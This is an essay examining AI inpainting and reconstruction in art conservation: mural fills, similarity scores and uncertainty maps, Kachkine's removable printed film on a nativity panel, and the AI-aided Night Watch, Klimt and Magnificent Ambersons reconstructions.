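Chinese wall paintings, including those in the cave temples at Dunhuang, are a popular subject for AI inpainting. *The Tyranny of Wholeness*, an essay on damaged Chinese art, describes a system that Jiao Licheng's team at Xidian University released in late 2024. It reportedly fills a damaged mural within five seconds and leaves traces "difficult to detect by the naked eye". The essay cites no publication for these claims. If the description is accurate, the system hides its repairs, unlike *tratteggio*, the hatching that stays visible up close.

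In the November 2026 study *Analyzing Atypical Local Features in Museum Artifacts using Generative Image Inpainting*, Kinoshita, Kuwata and colleagues hid intact parts of drums, masks and *kokeshi* (painted wooden dolls with a round head and a cylindrical body) from Japan's National Museum of Ethnology. They then had a model repaint the hidden parts. The method would be much the same for filling a loss in a mural.

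The first step is to draw a mask, which marks where the program will paint. Kinoshita and colleagues drew a rectangle around each part, such as a doll's body or the nose of a mask artifact, and trimmed it to the outline of the object. Masking a damaged wall is harder because a faded or stained area could count as either surviving or lost, and if the mask covers it, the program replaces the original paint with generated paint.

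The opposite mistake, failing to mark what is sound, also does harm. *FixAnything* (Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan, 2026) presents a model that cleans up faulty video views of 3D scenes and uses a marker for frames that are already correct. When the researchers left a correct frame unmarked in one test, the model repainted it and removed a wet floor sign.

The second step is conditioning, which means giving the model information that guides the fill. Kinoshita and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator, which they had trained further on the museum's photographs. They gave it the image with the part missing and a short text such as "a drum".

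The training photographs strongly shaped the results for the dolls. At first, the model painted a face into the hole no matter which part of the doll was missing. Most of the photographs had a face near the centre, so the model had linked the words "kokeshi doll" with a face in that position. The team fixed this by cutting each photograph into a head and a body and giving each part its own text.

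### What a similarity score measures

Developers test inpainting on paint that still exists, since they need to know the right answer. They hide an intact area, fill it and compare the fill with the original. One common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images, then

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ MSE)

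in decibels (dB), and a higher figure means a closer match. Two other measures, SSIM and LPIPS, compare local structure and the responses of a trained neural network.

None of them shows whether a painted figure is the right one. In Chinese Buddhist paintings, two bodhisattvas in similar robes and jewels often stand on either side of the Buddha Amitabha. A small Buddha in the crown identifies one as Guanyin, and a vase identifies the other as Dashizhi. If a hole of 200 by 200 pixels covered such a crown, an emblem of 20 by 20 pixels would take up 1% of the hole.

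- One model paints the wrong emblem, with an error of 0.3 at each of its 400 pixels, and gets everything else exactly right.
- Another model paints the right emblem but makes the whole patch too bright by 0.03, which few viewers would notice.

The squared errors add up to 36 in both cases, so both fills get 30.5 dB, even though the first changes the figure from Guanyin to Dashizhi.

Measures that rely on neural networks don't reliably solve this problem. Kim and colleagues, who planted false structures in brain scans, also compared existing restorations of medical and industrial images. Sharp images with invented details scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS than correct but slightly blurred ones. Experts can also disagree about which details are invented. When two of them marked the invented areas in 50 images, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well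 below the 0.60 that Kim and colleagues treat as acceptable. Murals might be easier for specialists who know the iconography, but this would need a separate test.

Artificial holes also have clean edges, while the paint around a real loss is often stained or flaking, which leaves a model less information to work from. Real damage is concentrated in certain places. Damp affects the foot of a wall most, and vandals tend to attack faces and eyes. Randomly hidden areas include a lot of plain background, so scores on them overstate how well a model would fill in a damaged face. The artificial gaps in inscriptions were likewise easier than real ones.

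### Uncertainty maps and shared errors

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so it produces a different fill each time it runs. To make an uncertainty map, the program fills the same hole several times and calculates the standard deviation of the results at each pixel. If five runs give a pixel a brightness of 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43, the standard deviation is about 0.014, and the map shows the pixel as nearly certain. If they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.28, and the map shows the pixel as very uncertain.

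Vuong and colleagues tested this on their 3D scenes in August 2026. They ran the model five times on scenes built from only six photographs and compared the spread of the results with the true images. The average PSNR was 25.7 dB in the quarter of pixels where the runs agreed most and 14.4 dB in the quarter where they agreed least. These correspond to typical errors of about 5% and 19% of the full brightness range, so the map did show where the worst areas were. The runs agreed on sky and ground and disagreed on buildings that no photograph showed.

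Vuong and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. Part of the difference may arise because sky is easy to paint. Neighbouring patches have similar colours, so even a careless fill has a small error. The equivalent on a mural would be a map that marks the plain background as safe and the figures as doubtful, which a conservator already knows. The useful test would be whether the map distinguishes a correct face from an incorrect one.

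The measure also gives little information about the alternatives. If three of five runs put a vase in the crown and two put a Buddha there, the map shows a small bright patch. Showing the five fills side by side would be much more informative. A patch can also be bright for a trivial reason, such as when every run paints the same leaf pattern but shifts it by a few pixels.

Agreement between runs is not proof of accuracy. For repeated fills of one pixel, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

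average squared error = spread² + (average fill − true value)²

The map measures only the first part of the error, the spread between runs. In the example, the five fills lie between 0.39 and 0.43 and average 0.41. If the original brightness was 0.80, they are wrong by about 0.39, yet the map marks the pixel as nearly certain. The second part of the error is common to all runs because they use the same network, training pictures and surroundings. Doing a hundred runs would give a more precise measure of the spread but would not reduce this error.

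The dolls with misplaced faces are a good example. The face appeared whichever part was missing, so repeated runs would have kept putting a face on the doll's body. Iagaru and colleagues warn more generally that when a generative model strays from the kind of image it should produce, the spread of its outputs can make a hallucination look like a high-confidence feature. Running several models with different training data would expose some of these errors, but models trained on the same few thousand photographs of murals would probably still make many of the same mistakes.

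### Typical fills for unusual paintings

Kinoshita and colleagues were trying to find the unusual parts of objects, not restore them, and they used the model's mistakes as a measure. For each region, such as Vietnam, they trained a version of the model on objects from everywhere else. They then hid parts of five objects from that region, filled each part five times and measured the difference from the original with LPIPS, where a higher score means a larger difference. The test covered 60 objects from twelve regions.

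| Hidden part | Average difference | What the model painted |
|---|---|---|
| Side of a drum, Indonesia | 0.739 | More cords than the original has |
| Nose of a mask, Vietnam | 0.614 | A plausible nose without the painted pattern |
| Body of a doll, Miyagi (Japan) | 0.613 | Similar colours in a different pattern |
| Body of a doll, Yamagata (Japan) | 0.430 | Similar stripes |
| Skin of a drum, Iran | 0.426 | A similar surface in a slightly different colour |

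The poor fills looked plausible. Only someone with the original photograph could see that the cords on the Indonesian drum were wrong. On the dolls, the model rarely reproduced specific motifs such as flowers on branches, and usually replaced them with more common flowers or stripes. Where the original had little decoration, the model sometimes added ornament.

This is direct evidence that a fill can erase the features that make an object distinctive, but the study probably exaggerates the effect for a mural project. Kinoshita and colleagues kept the region's own objects out of the training data, while a team working on Dunhuang would train on images from Dunhuang. They did not train a second model with those objects included, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from leaving them out. The size of the hole also matters. The sides of the drums had the highest scores of any part,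 and they were among the largest areas to fill and had the least surrounding context.

The team also made choices that may understate the problem. It removed the least typical photographs before training, including 40% of the drums, and tested the five most typical objects from each region. A unique motif would be harder to predict than anything in the test. If a scene survives on only one wall and its middle is lost, no training collection contains the missing part, so every model is in the same position as the one trained without photographs from Vietnam.

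Over many restorations, common motifs would also appear too often in the filled murals, as the name Dionysios did in the 100 restored inscriptions.

### Leaving losses unfilled

*The Tyranny of Wholeness* argues that leaving an object incomplete should be as legitimate a choice as restoring it. When filling the losses in a mural took months or years of skilled work, people often left them because they lacked the money or time. Now that a program can fill them almost for free, people need a reason to leave a gap, and the essay offers several.

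The essay's main argument is that damage is evidence too. It discusses stone reliefs from the tombs of Han dynasty China, most of which survive only as fragments. Fractures reflect the structure of the stone and the force that broke it, and weathering reflects two thousand years of exposure. An incorrect join from an earlier repair shows how people at that time understood the picture. A restoration that corrects the join or smooths the surface replaces this later history with a guess about the original. The essay also draws on the Austrian art historian Alois Riegl, who held that visible wear has an "age value" that people can feel without training.

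The essay's second argument is that image models are biased towards completeness, partly because they learn by removing noise and therefore treat cracks as something to remove. This reason is weak, because the noise is random interference that developers add during training, and a model trained on cracked reliefs would learn to paint cracks. The point about training data is better, because most pictures on the internet show undamaged things. Users also often list words such as "cracked" and "weathered" among the features a model should avoid.

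The case for filling losses rests on legibility, which was Brandi's concern too. A specialist who has studied hundreds of similar scenes can look past the holes, but most visitors can't, so they get little from the wall. The essay accepts that archaeologists need restorations to approach the original appearance. Its own proposals are for using fragments in modern design, in places such as subway stations and cafés, and don't cover how a museum could explain a half-lost painting to visitors.

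A digital fill weakens the essay's main objection because it leaves the wall unchanged. It can also serve as the separate edition that Mora, Mora and Philippot said a picture lacks, if viewers can always compare it with the unfilled image. An invisible fill that circulates alone doesn't meet this condition. Most people will know a remote mural only from images, so they would take the filled version for the mural's actual appearance.

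Legibility also doesn't require filling everything. In the museum study, the model did best on repeated stripes and plain surfaces, where a mistake would matter least. A similar fill could complete a mural's border of repeated ornament and make the whole wall easier to follow. Where the emblem in a bodhisattva's crown is missing, a neutral tone would make the hole less noticeable without identifying the figure, and a caption could explain that the figure was either Guanyin or Dashizhi.

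## A removable printed restoration on a damaged painting

A digital fill leaves a damaged picture untouched, but people looking at the original still see the holes. Alex Kachkine, an engineering graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who restores paintings as a hobby, developed a way to apply such a fill to the painting itself. Kachkine prints the missing parts on a transparent film thinner than a human hair and attaches it to the damaged surface with varnish, and a conservator can later peel it off. The method appeared in *Nature* in June 2025, and nearly all the evidence about it comes from one painting.

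That painting is an oil on panel, about 50 by 60 cm, of shepherds adoring the newborn Christ. Kachkine bought it in 2022 at an auction of the contents of a house in Brittany. According to the supplement to the 2024 preprint, *Physical restoration of a painting with a digitally-constructed mask*, the film sticks properly only to a flat surface and saves the most time on pictures with many small losses in fine detail. Kachkine therefore looked for a smooth, badly damaged oil painting on a hard support, so the results show the method close to its best.

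### Cleaning and scanning

Kachkine first had to remove what earlier restorers had added. Diluted isopropanol took off the top varnish. Water dissolved the watercolour painted over the holes, including most of the infant's face, and white spirit removed the yellowed varnish underneath. No solvent worked on the smears of old epoxy, so Kachkine scraped them with a scalpel. Kachkine left some epoxy and some oil retouching in place because removing them might have damaged the original paint.

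Kachkine then glued a loose board back onto the panel and scanned the surface in sections. The scan doesn't show which paint is from the fifteenth century and which is remaining retouching. If software fills a hole by extending old retouching, it continues an earlier restorer's work, much as a language model trained on edited inscriptions continues the editors' guesses.

Cleaning is also the only irreversible step. The watercolour face was crude, so its loss matters little, but it now exists only in photographs.

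### Where the new paint came from

Some of the fills match the surrounding colour, some repeat a pattern that survives elsewhere in the painting, and some copy the artist's other works, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Graduate Student Develops an A.I.-Based Approach to Restore Time-Damaged Artwork*, which summarises a commentary by Hartmut Kutzke, a chemist at the University of Oslo's Museum of Cultural History.

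Kachkine told PYMNTS, in *MIT Student Invents Breakthrough Art Restoration Technique*, that the software tools work inside Adobe's programs and include partial convolution models. Partial convolution is older than the diffusion models now used on murals. The network fills a hole from its edge inwards, calculating each new point only from points it already has. This leaves little room for error when the hole is a scratch across a blue robe, with blue paint on both sides. None of these accounts gives the number of losses that each source filled.

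The infant's head was the hardest loss to restore, and accounts of how it was done differ. Art-Test's *Will AI take over restoration?* (2025) credits AI models with reconstructing part of it. But Kachkine copied the head and face from another painting, *The Presentation in the Temple* in Washington, according to Hatfield's *Mechanical engineer develops AI-generated digital masks to restore damaged paintings* (2025). The supplement also describes the head as a transfer.

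The choice of that painting depends on Kachkine's attribution of the panel to the Master of the Prado Adoration of the Magi, an anonymous Netherlandish painter with six known works. Four of the six are almost exactly the same size as the panel, and all but one have the same trefoil border on a robe. The Master's infants are nearly the same size as the damaged one, which suggests that the workshop reused templates. Kachkine did not date the wood, analyse the pigments or take infrared images, and says the attribution served only to find similar pictures to borrow from.

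To choose a face, Kachkine laid three of the Master's infants, from paintings in Birmingham, Madrid and Washington, over the damaged one. All three were the right size, which gave "the liberty to choose a specific infant", according to the supplement. Martin Schongauer's version of the scene, in Berlin, was a fourth possible model, but the damaged painting differs from it in several details, including the infant's limbs. The evidence therefore supports a face of this general type and size, but Kachkine chose the particular one.

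The reasoning is also somewhat circular, because the infant's size helped support the attribution, which then justified borrowing an infant from the Master's work. The restored panel now has a face copied from that work. An art historian who saw only a photograph could count the face as further evidence that the Master painted the panel.

### From file to film

Kachkine's software compared the completed image with the scan and mapped every region that needed paint. MIT News' *Have a damaged painting?* reports 5,612 regions in 57,314 colours. The supplement gives 5,712 regions in one place, so one of the two figures is probably an error. Together the fills cover 662 cm², about 22% of the picture.

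An inkjet printer puts the colours on one film and the same pattern in white on another. Coloured ink is translucent, so without the white behind it the damage would show through. The two layers have to line up closely. Masks from commercial printers were off by 0.2 to 0.3 mm on average, enough to leave a white fringe around the fills. Kachkine therefore aligned the layers by hand, using a water-soluble adhesive that let small sections slide into place.

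Even so, the finished mask was off by about 0.12 mm. Kachkine used research on human colour vision to decide which losses to fill, and left out any smaller than 0.42 mm². An earlier mask had several thousand more tiny fills, but many missed their holes and some covered undamaged paint.

To attach the mask, Kachkine varnished the painting, laid the film on it, pressed out the water with a cloth and flattened the creases through a plastic sheet. A little solvent made the creased areas transparent again. In a few places the white ink still showed, so Kachkine painted over it by hand with grey watercolour.

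### Three and a half hours

MIT News says the process took 3.5 hours "from start to finish", about 66 times faster than traditional methods. But PetaPixel's *New Digital Art Restoration Method Can Save the World's Dying Artworks* (2025) gives 3 hours 26 minutes for applying the restoration, and the supplement also uses the figure for that step. Cleaning and repairing the panel took additional time.

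Nobody restored the same painting by hand for comparison. The supplement estimates how long painting by hand would have taken, under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumption | Colours mixed | Mixing | Painting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude repair with a broad brush | 88 | 66 min | 55 min | 2 hours |
| Comparable result | 12,118 | 101 hours | 131 hours | 232 hours |
| Exact copy of the mask, point by point | 57,314 | 716 hours | 10,262 hours | 10,978 hours |

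The figure of 66 comes from the middle row (232.4 ÷ 3.5), assuming a restorer takes 30 seconds to mix each shade and 3 seconds to paint each 0.42 mm² patch. With 3,000 shades instead of 12,118, the total would fall to about 156 hours, and the mask would be 45 times faster. A restorer using *tratteggio* hatching would mix far fewer shades but might paint more slowly.

The mask is almost certainly much faster on a panel like this one. Kachkine once spent nine months working part-time on a baroque painting with a similar number of losses. But PYMNTS reports that the whole treatment is only four to five times faster when Kachkine includes the cleaning. If the estimate of 232 hours is right, the other work takes between 54 and 73 hours, so the 3.5 hours are about a twentieth of the job.

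### Can it come off?

Kachkine applied a prototype mask and removed it two months later. Apart from a little dust, it had not changed noticeably. The mask peels away from the bottom edge because the bond between its varnish and the painting's varnish is deliberately weak. Where it sticks, a cotton tip soaked in isopropanol loosens it, and white spirit can dissolve it completely.

This is good evidence that a conservator can remove a recent mask, but weaker evidence that one can remove an old mask. According to the supplement, a treatment should ideally last a century, and the trial took place in a controlled room where nobody moved the painting. Kutzke, quoted in Cosmos' *New AI-driven approach restores damaged paintings in just hours*, warns that once the painting is sealed in a frame, air trapped between the paint and the mask forms a small climate of its own, where humidity or slowly evaporating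 chemicals could gradually damage the painting. He recommends careful monitoring.

### Can a viewer see it?

A removable addition can still mislead viewers. If a museum printed a mask so fine that nobody could see where the fills began, a conservator could remove it in an afternoon, but until then visitors would mistake the infant's face for fifteenth-century paint. Photographs taken in the meantime would still be misleading after the mask was removed. The Venice Charter's requirement that additions be distinguishable is therefore separate from the requirement that they be reversible, and a restoration can meet one without the other. Permanent hatching, for example, would be visible but hard to undo.

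Kachkine says the fills are visible. The supplement describes the printed areas as easy to distinguish from the paint beside them, and Hatfield agrees, but neither describes a test with viewers or says from how far away the difference is visible. Kachkine told PYMNTS that the fills show because the software fills only the damage that human vision is sensitive to. But this determines which holes get filled, not whether anyone notices the fills, and the colour matching is meant to make them blend in.

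The fills seem to be detectable at present because print looks different from old paint. Better printers would remove that difference, so it is a weak safeguard. Restorers using *tratteggio* follow a rule that keeps their fills visible, but the mask has no such rule. Viewers also cannot tell a safe fill from a doubtful one, because the blue that continues a robe across a scratch is printed in the same ink as the face borrowed from Washington. Similarly, *praefectus* and *nautis* have the same brackets in the transcription of the Pilate stone.

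The fills begin as a digital file, so a museum could easily improve the result by printing the infant's head as hatching or in a neutral tone, while keeping the fills for the scratches closely matched. It could also hang the map of the 5,612 regions beside the painting.

### Is every change on record?

Kachkine argues that the stored file will give conservators a hundred years from now an extremely clear account of what someone did to the painting. The file records the position and colour of every printed fill. This is an advance over hand retouching, where a later conservator has to work out from the surface which strokes are new.

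The digital file does not record everything done to the panel. The grey watercolour touches and small shifts in alignment came after printing, and the cleaning is recorded only in photographs and written notes. The file also doesn't explain why each colour was used, so someone who opened it would need the published account to learn that the infant's face, one of thousands of fills, came from another painting. Labelling each region with its source would solve this with little effort. A visitor who sees only the painting on the wall would still not see this information.

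### Paintings that would otherwise stay in storage

The strongest argument for the method is that it could lower the cost of restoration. About 70% of the paintings in institutional collections are not on display, partly because restoring them costs so much, and museums spend their budgets on the most valuable ones. Kachkine hopes the film will allow museums to display some of the others. Museums can already show a digital restoration beside an untouched original, but many visitors would rather see the painting whole.

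The film would suit only some of these works. Kachkine rules out thick, textured paint, such as that of many Impressionists, because the film would not lie flat and peeling it off might damage the surface. Using it on fragile materials such as tempera and watercolour is also risky. Paintings stay in storage partly because of damage and partly because museums lack space.

According to Smithsonian magazine, Kutzke says modern conservators are wary of any retouching because damage is part of a work's history. They may prefer to reattach loose flakes of paint in their original places. He accepts retouching that is absolutely necessary and reversible. Anna Pelagotti, writing for Art-Test, asks, but does not answer, how automatic completion fits with the principles of authenticity and recognisable intervention.

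The savings matter most for obscure paintings, but scholars have studied these works least, so there is usually less evidence about what the losses contained. According to the supplement, restorers could fill a painting of unknown origin with features from visually similar works. That would make it presentable, but the borrowed parts would be conjecture. Kachkine wants conservators involved at every stage, which would help, but museums can't afford their time for these paintings. Museums can also usually wait for better evidence, because stored works seldom need urgent treatment. Kachkine bought a neglected panel partly because museums generally keep theirs in stable conditions.

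Since publication, Kachkine has told PYMNTS about work with Italy's culture ministry on frescoes in earthquake-damaged chapels in Tuscany. Frescoes would be a hard test because their plaster is often uneven and they normally have no varnish. In March 2026, *Old masters, new methods* (Roy, 2026) still described only the nativity panel.

Conservators in New York have used AI to identify changes to a painting, but not to repaint it. Keenan (2026), in *AI helps conservators uncover lost details in William Merritt Chase painting*, describes the treatment of *A Comfortable Corner*, which the American artist painted around 1888. Suzanne Siano's team used AI to combine a colour image of the painting with an old black-and-white photograph, apparently taken before a heavy restoration in the 1960s, and show where the two differed. A curl of hair below the sitter's ear had gone, parts of a screen had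 faded, and paint covered some letters of Chase's signature. Siano thinks an earlier restorer may have mistaken the signature for part of the carpet.

The composite showed the team where to examine the canvas itself. Siano also suspects that earlier conservators, cleaning towards what they took to be the original surface, removed changes that Chase had made, and no film or file can reverse such a loss. The team also found changes by Chase on the canvas that do not appear in the photograph, so the photograph is an incomplete guide.

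## Rebuilding lost parts from copies, photographs and scripts

Kachkine had no picture of the infant's lost face and had to use a face from another painting. Some lost works are better documented. Movers cut the edges off Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* in 1715, but another painter had already copied the whole picture. A fire in 1945 destroyed three large paintings by Gustav Klimt, but black-and-white photographs of them survive. In 1942 the film studio RKO cut about 43 minutes from Orson Welles's *The Magnificent Ambersons* and later destroyed the footage, but the script and photographs from the set remain. In each case a team has used AI to turn the record into something closer to the lost original.

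Such a record covers some features of the missing part and leaves out others. A copy can show where a man stood without showing how Rembrandt painted his sleeve. It is therefore more useful to grade a reconstruction feature by feature than to call the whole of it accurate or inaccurate. This section uses three grades:

- **Documented:** a record of that particular feature survives, such as a pose in a copy or a line in a script.
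- **Inferred:** related evidence favours it, through an argument that other people can check.
- **Invented:** nothing that survives favours it over the alternatives.

Inferred and invented features are both conjectures. The London Charter, a set of principles for digital reconstructions of heritage, asks teams to make differences like the one between them clear to users.

### The edges of *The Night Watch*

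In 1715 the painting moved to Amsterdam's city hall, now the Royal Palace on Dam Square. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), it was too large for the doors, so the movers trimmed it. Nobody knows why they also trimmed the top and bottom, since the room was high enough. The strips have never turned up.

The surviving canvas measures 379.5 by 436 cm, and the reconstruction measures 393.1 by 507.4 cm, according to the Rijksmuseum's *For the first time in 300 years The Night Watch is complete*. The reconstruction adds 64.4 cm on the left, about 7 cm on the right, and 13.6 cm across the top and bottom combined. These additions cover about 3.4 m², or 17% of the whole picture. About three quarters of the added area is on the left, where the surviving canvas is missing three figures, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

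The museum's main source was a small copy attributed to Gerrit Lundens, who probably painted it between 1642 and 1655. Gulf Today (2021) reports that the copy differs from Rembrandt's painting in style and colour and shows the scene from a slightly different perspective. Strips enlarged and printed from the copy's edges would therefore not have matched the painting.

Robert Erdmann, the museum's senior scientist, could have hired a painter to adapt the edges of Lundens's copy. He told Big Think that there was nothing wrong with that, but that the result would contain traces of the painter's own style. He trained a series of neural networks instead. Lundens copied the whole picture, so Erdmann could train the networks on the 83% of the original that survives and the matching parts of the copy. From these they learned how Rembrandt's version differs from Lundens's. Erdmann then had them convert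 the edges, which survive only in the copy, in the same way.

This reconstruction had a much stronger basis than a model filling a hole in a mural, because Lundens's copy showed what was in the strips. But the networks could not correct his errors. If he simplified a face or left out an object near the edge, the reconstruction has the same fault in a more convincing style.

The copy's small size also limits the reconstruction. According to Big Think, the copy had to be enlarged about five times, so a face 20 cm high in Rembrandt's painting would be about 4 cm high in the copy. The networks had to supply anything finer than Lundens could paint at that scale, such as the texture of Rembrandt's brushwork, from what they had learned on the rest of Rembrandt's canvas.

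| Feature of the strips | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The three figures, their places and poses | The Lundens copy | Documented |
| Width and height of the strips | Proportions of the copies | Inferred |
| Colours | The copy, corrected by comparing the surviving part in both versions | Inferred |
| Brushwork and fine detail | Rembrandt's manner elsewhere in the painting | Invented |

A good test of the third row would be to hide a strip at the left of the surviving canvas, train the networks on the rest, and compare their output for that strip with Rembrandt's paint. This would show how far the colours can drift in a region the networks have not seen, but it would not reveal mistakes that Lundens made only in the lost part.

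The museum printed the strips on canvas and placed them around the painting in June 2021. Its director, Taco Dibbits, says in La Prensa Latina's *Rijksmuseum displays AI restored version of The Night Watch* that they were there for three months, so they came down because the display was meant to be temporary. Pieter Roelofs, its head of paintings and sculpture, presented the work as one attempt among several, saying in Hyperallergic's *See Rembrandt’s “The Night Watch” in Its Entirety, Thanks to AI Restoration* that each generation has tried to reconstruct the painting with the tools it had. The museum made a bolder claim in the title of its announcement, which calls the painting complete again.

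Because the strips stood beside the old canvas, no new material covered Rembrandt's paint, and the museum could remove them without solvents. The boundary was also easy to explain, since everything beyond the edge of the old canvas was new. That boundary can become invisible in a photograph of the whole picture, as *tratteggio* hatching can.

The strips also changed the composition by moving the two main figures, Captain Frans Banninck Cocq and Lieutenant Willem van Ruytenburch, to the right of the centre, which ArtReview describes as Rembrandt's intention. This is probably the most important thing a visitor could learn from the display, and blank strips of the same width would have shown it equally well.

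### Colours for Klimt's burned paintings

In 1894 Austria's education ministry commissioned Klimt to decorate a ceiling at the University of Vienna with paintings of its faculties. The professors hated his *Philosophy*, *Medicine* and *Jurisprudence*, and Klimt bought them back. The paintings were in Immendorf Castle in Lower Austria when SS officers burned it down in May 1945.

Google Arts & Culture and the Belvedere museum in Vienna published coloured versions in 2021. Their engineer, Emil Wallner, in *The Klimt Color Enigma*, points out that a black-and-white photograph holds only a third of the information in a colour one. A colour image has three numbers at each point, for red, green and blue, and a common way to turn them into a single grey value is

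grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

On a scale from 0 to 255, a pure red (255, 0, 0), a darker green (0, 130, 0) and a strong blue (60, 50, 255) all give a grey of about 76. The photograph therefore rules out most colours for each point but still allows very different ones. Real photographs are harder to interpret than this formula suggests, because many early plates responded weakly to red, which made it look too dark. Wallner does not mention correcting for this.

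Wallner first trained a network only on the team's 80 images of Klimt's coloured works. It learned his palette but could not colour a scene coherently. A second program, trained on a million photographs of real things, coloured scenes coherently, but because it had not been trained on art, it produced lively skin tones and a blue-grey sky. A third let a person put a few dots of colour on the picture, then spread those colours to similar areas.

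The final network combined these approaches. Wallner trained it first on 91,749 artworks by several thousand artists, to teach it where objects end and how painters colour them, and then on the Klimt images. During training it received each work in black and white, with a few random patches in their true colours. This taught it to treat the patches as correct and to carry their colours into areas with a similar shape or texture.

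Franz Smola, a curator at the Belvedere, supplied the patches for the lost paintings. He collected every comment he could find on the three works, about ten pages in all, and looked for the same motifs in Klimt's surviving paintings. The critic Ludwig Hevesi, for example, wrote in 1903 that the three goddesses in *Jurisprudence* had golden snakes in their hair. Similar snakes appear in Klimt's *Beethoven Frieze* from about the same time, so the team used their shade of gold.

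Some comments are less literal. Hevesi later called the same painting a luxury hell in which martyrs "bleed rubies", which suggests red but could also describe the picture's mood. Klimt reworked the paintings for years after he first exhibited them, so an early review may describe colours he later changed.

| Feature | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Figures, composition, light and dark | Photographs | Documented |
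| Gold snakes in *Jurisprudence* | Hevesi's review | Documented |
| The shade of that gold | The *Beethoven Frieze* | Inferred |
| Green sky in *Philosophy* | Partly press accounts | Green partly documented, shade inferred |
| Overall palette | 80 images of Klimt's other works | Inferred |
| Any particular robe or body that no writer described | The network's training | Invented |

The green sky shows how much the written evidence mattered. Wallner called the effect shocking "because you expect it to be something else", according to Smithsonian Magazine. A model relies on similar expectations, and Wallner writes that the last round of training gave the network a "prejudice" for Klimt's usual colours and motifs. If Klimt made an equally strange choice that no critic mentioned, the network would probably have painted something more typical, as the model that filled in the museum dolls did with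 their rarer patterns. The risk is considerable here because these paintings shocked people who knew Klimt's other work.

Smola was more hopeful. He said that the team could colour the paintings "even in the places where we had no knowledge", and that machine learning gave them good assumptions about what Klimt used. The palette is a reasonable assumption. But this kind of network produces a colour for every point, with or without evidence, so the fact that it filled those places is not evidence that the colours are right.

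The colour patches were always right in training, but the colours the team applied were sometimes only Smola's best judgement. The network could not treat those as less certain. It could spread the gold of the snakes to other winding shapes, and a viewer could not tell the gold Hevesi saw from the gold the network added.

The team also ran the program repeatedly until the picture matched the ten pages of commentary and Smola's opinion, so the picture's agreement with the critics cannot count as a check on the result. A fair check would be to remove a surviving Klimt painting from the training set, turn it grey, supply only the sort of hints that a critic's review contains, and measure how far the program's colours were from the real ones. Wallner reports no such test.

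Published reservations mostly concern the thin evidence. TheCollector's *Here's How AI Helped Recover Lost Paintings by Gustav Klimt* calls the written sources scarce and insufficient for a complete picture of the works. The Next Web (2021) says nobody may ever know how close the colours are, but considers them the closest people have come to seeing the originals. Google varies in how firmly it describes the result. One sentence in its *How machine learning revived long lost masterpieces by Klimt* refers both to colours that Klimt "might have used" and to restoring the paintings to their "fully colored beauty".

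The captions are clearer, since each picture appears online as "recolored with Artificial Intelligence", and readers of the caption should not mistake it for a colour photograph. But the caption does not distinguish between parts of the image. A second version that kept colour only where a critic or a matching motif supports it, and left the rest grey, would show how much of the result is based on Smola's research.

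### What remains of Welles's *Ambersons*

Welles's version of *The Magnificent Ambersons*, about the decline of a wealthy Midwestern family, ran 131 minutes. After a bad preview, RKO cut it to 88 and replaced the bleak ending with a happy one. The studio later burned the negatives to recover the silver and free storage space. Ray Kelly, who runs a Welles fan site, says in KQED's *An Orson Welles Film Was Horribly Edited* that only 13 of the 73 scenes were left unchanged.

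The usual figure of 43 minutes is the difference between the two running times. Since the 88-minute version includes a new ending, more than 43 minutes of Welles's version must be missing. The losses are also spread through most of the film, so a reconstruction would have to alter familiar scenes as well as add new ones.

The film is unusually well documented. SlashFilm's *An Orson Welles Classic Is Getting Destroyed Footage Remade* lists the script, sketches, enlarged frames and Welles's notes, which the scholar Robert Carringer used for a book-length reconstruction on paper. The filmmaker Brian Rose spent years turning the same kind of material into animated scenes. Rose's drawings were clearly not footage from 1942, so viewers could follow the lost story and still see which parts were new.

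Fable, a start-up founded by Edward Saatchi, announced a photographic version in September 2025, with Rose on the team. The Daily Star's *AI to resurrect Orson Welles’ lost masterpiece at Venice* describes the plan. A model called FILM-1 generates keyframes, still images of selected moments, and the team works out how the camera moved between them. The team rebuilds the sets from production photographs. For some sequences, it films living actors and uses AI to approximate the original cast's faces and poses. The voices combine live readings and synthetic speech.

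| Feature of the lost scenes | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Story, order of scenes, dialogue | Script and Welles's notes | Documented |
| Sets and costumes in shots with a surviving image | Production photographs and enlarged frames | Documented |
| Parts of a set outside any photograph | The rest of the set, and surviving scenes filmed there | Inferred |
| Camera movement | Script, sketches and frames | Inferred |
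| Likeness and sound of the actors | The surviving 88 minutes | Documented in general |
| Expressions, gestures, pauses and tone of voice | A new actor and the model | Invented |

At 24 frames a second, 43 minutes of film has 61,920 frames, so even a thousand surviving images would record fewer than 2% of them. One good photograph of a staircase can serve for a whole scene, because the staircase looks the same in every frame. But a face changes from one frame to the next, and a photograph of Anne Baxter in the middle of a line doesn't show how she finished it.

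Using living actors makes the performance more human but no better documented. The film would show Baxter's face with an expression that somebody else made more than eighty years later. A viewer might reasonably admire the acting and credit it to Baxter.

The model's tendencies can also change the story. Anthony Ha's TechCrunch article *Okay, I’m slightly less mad about that ‘Magnificent Ambersons’ AI project* (2026) reports that the program gave one actor two heads and made the women look too happy. The happy faces are more worrying than the extra head, which anyone would notice, because they look normal and because they make the film more cheerful, as did the ending that RKO added against Welles's wishes.

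### Walls, props and faces

Filmmakers who use such models on their own footage have had to decide what a model may invent. In *Hybrid Cinematography*, Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) studied seven of them, including three directors of photography. The study concerned newly filmed scenes. Some video models can show a recorded performance as if the camera had moved differently, but they have to make up whatever the real camera did not record.

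Tran and colleagues give three reasons why this happens. The camera may never have filmed a surface from a suitable direction. It may have been too far away to record the detail that a close shot needs. Or it may have missed what a performer was doing at that instant. More filming can fix the first two problems, because a wall can be filmed again later, but it cannot recover a missed moment of a performance.

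The distinction also explains why the *Night Watch* strips rest on better evidence than the new *Ambersons* scenes. Lundens's copy shows all of the lost strips and mainly lacks detail. Fable has a good record of the places but a very poor one of what happened in them from moment to moment.

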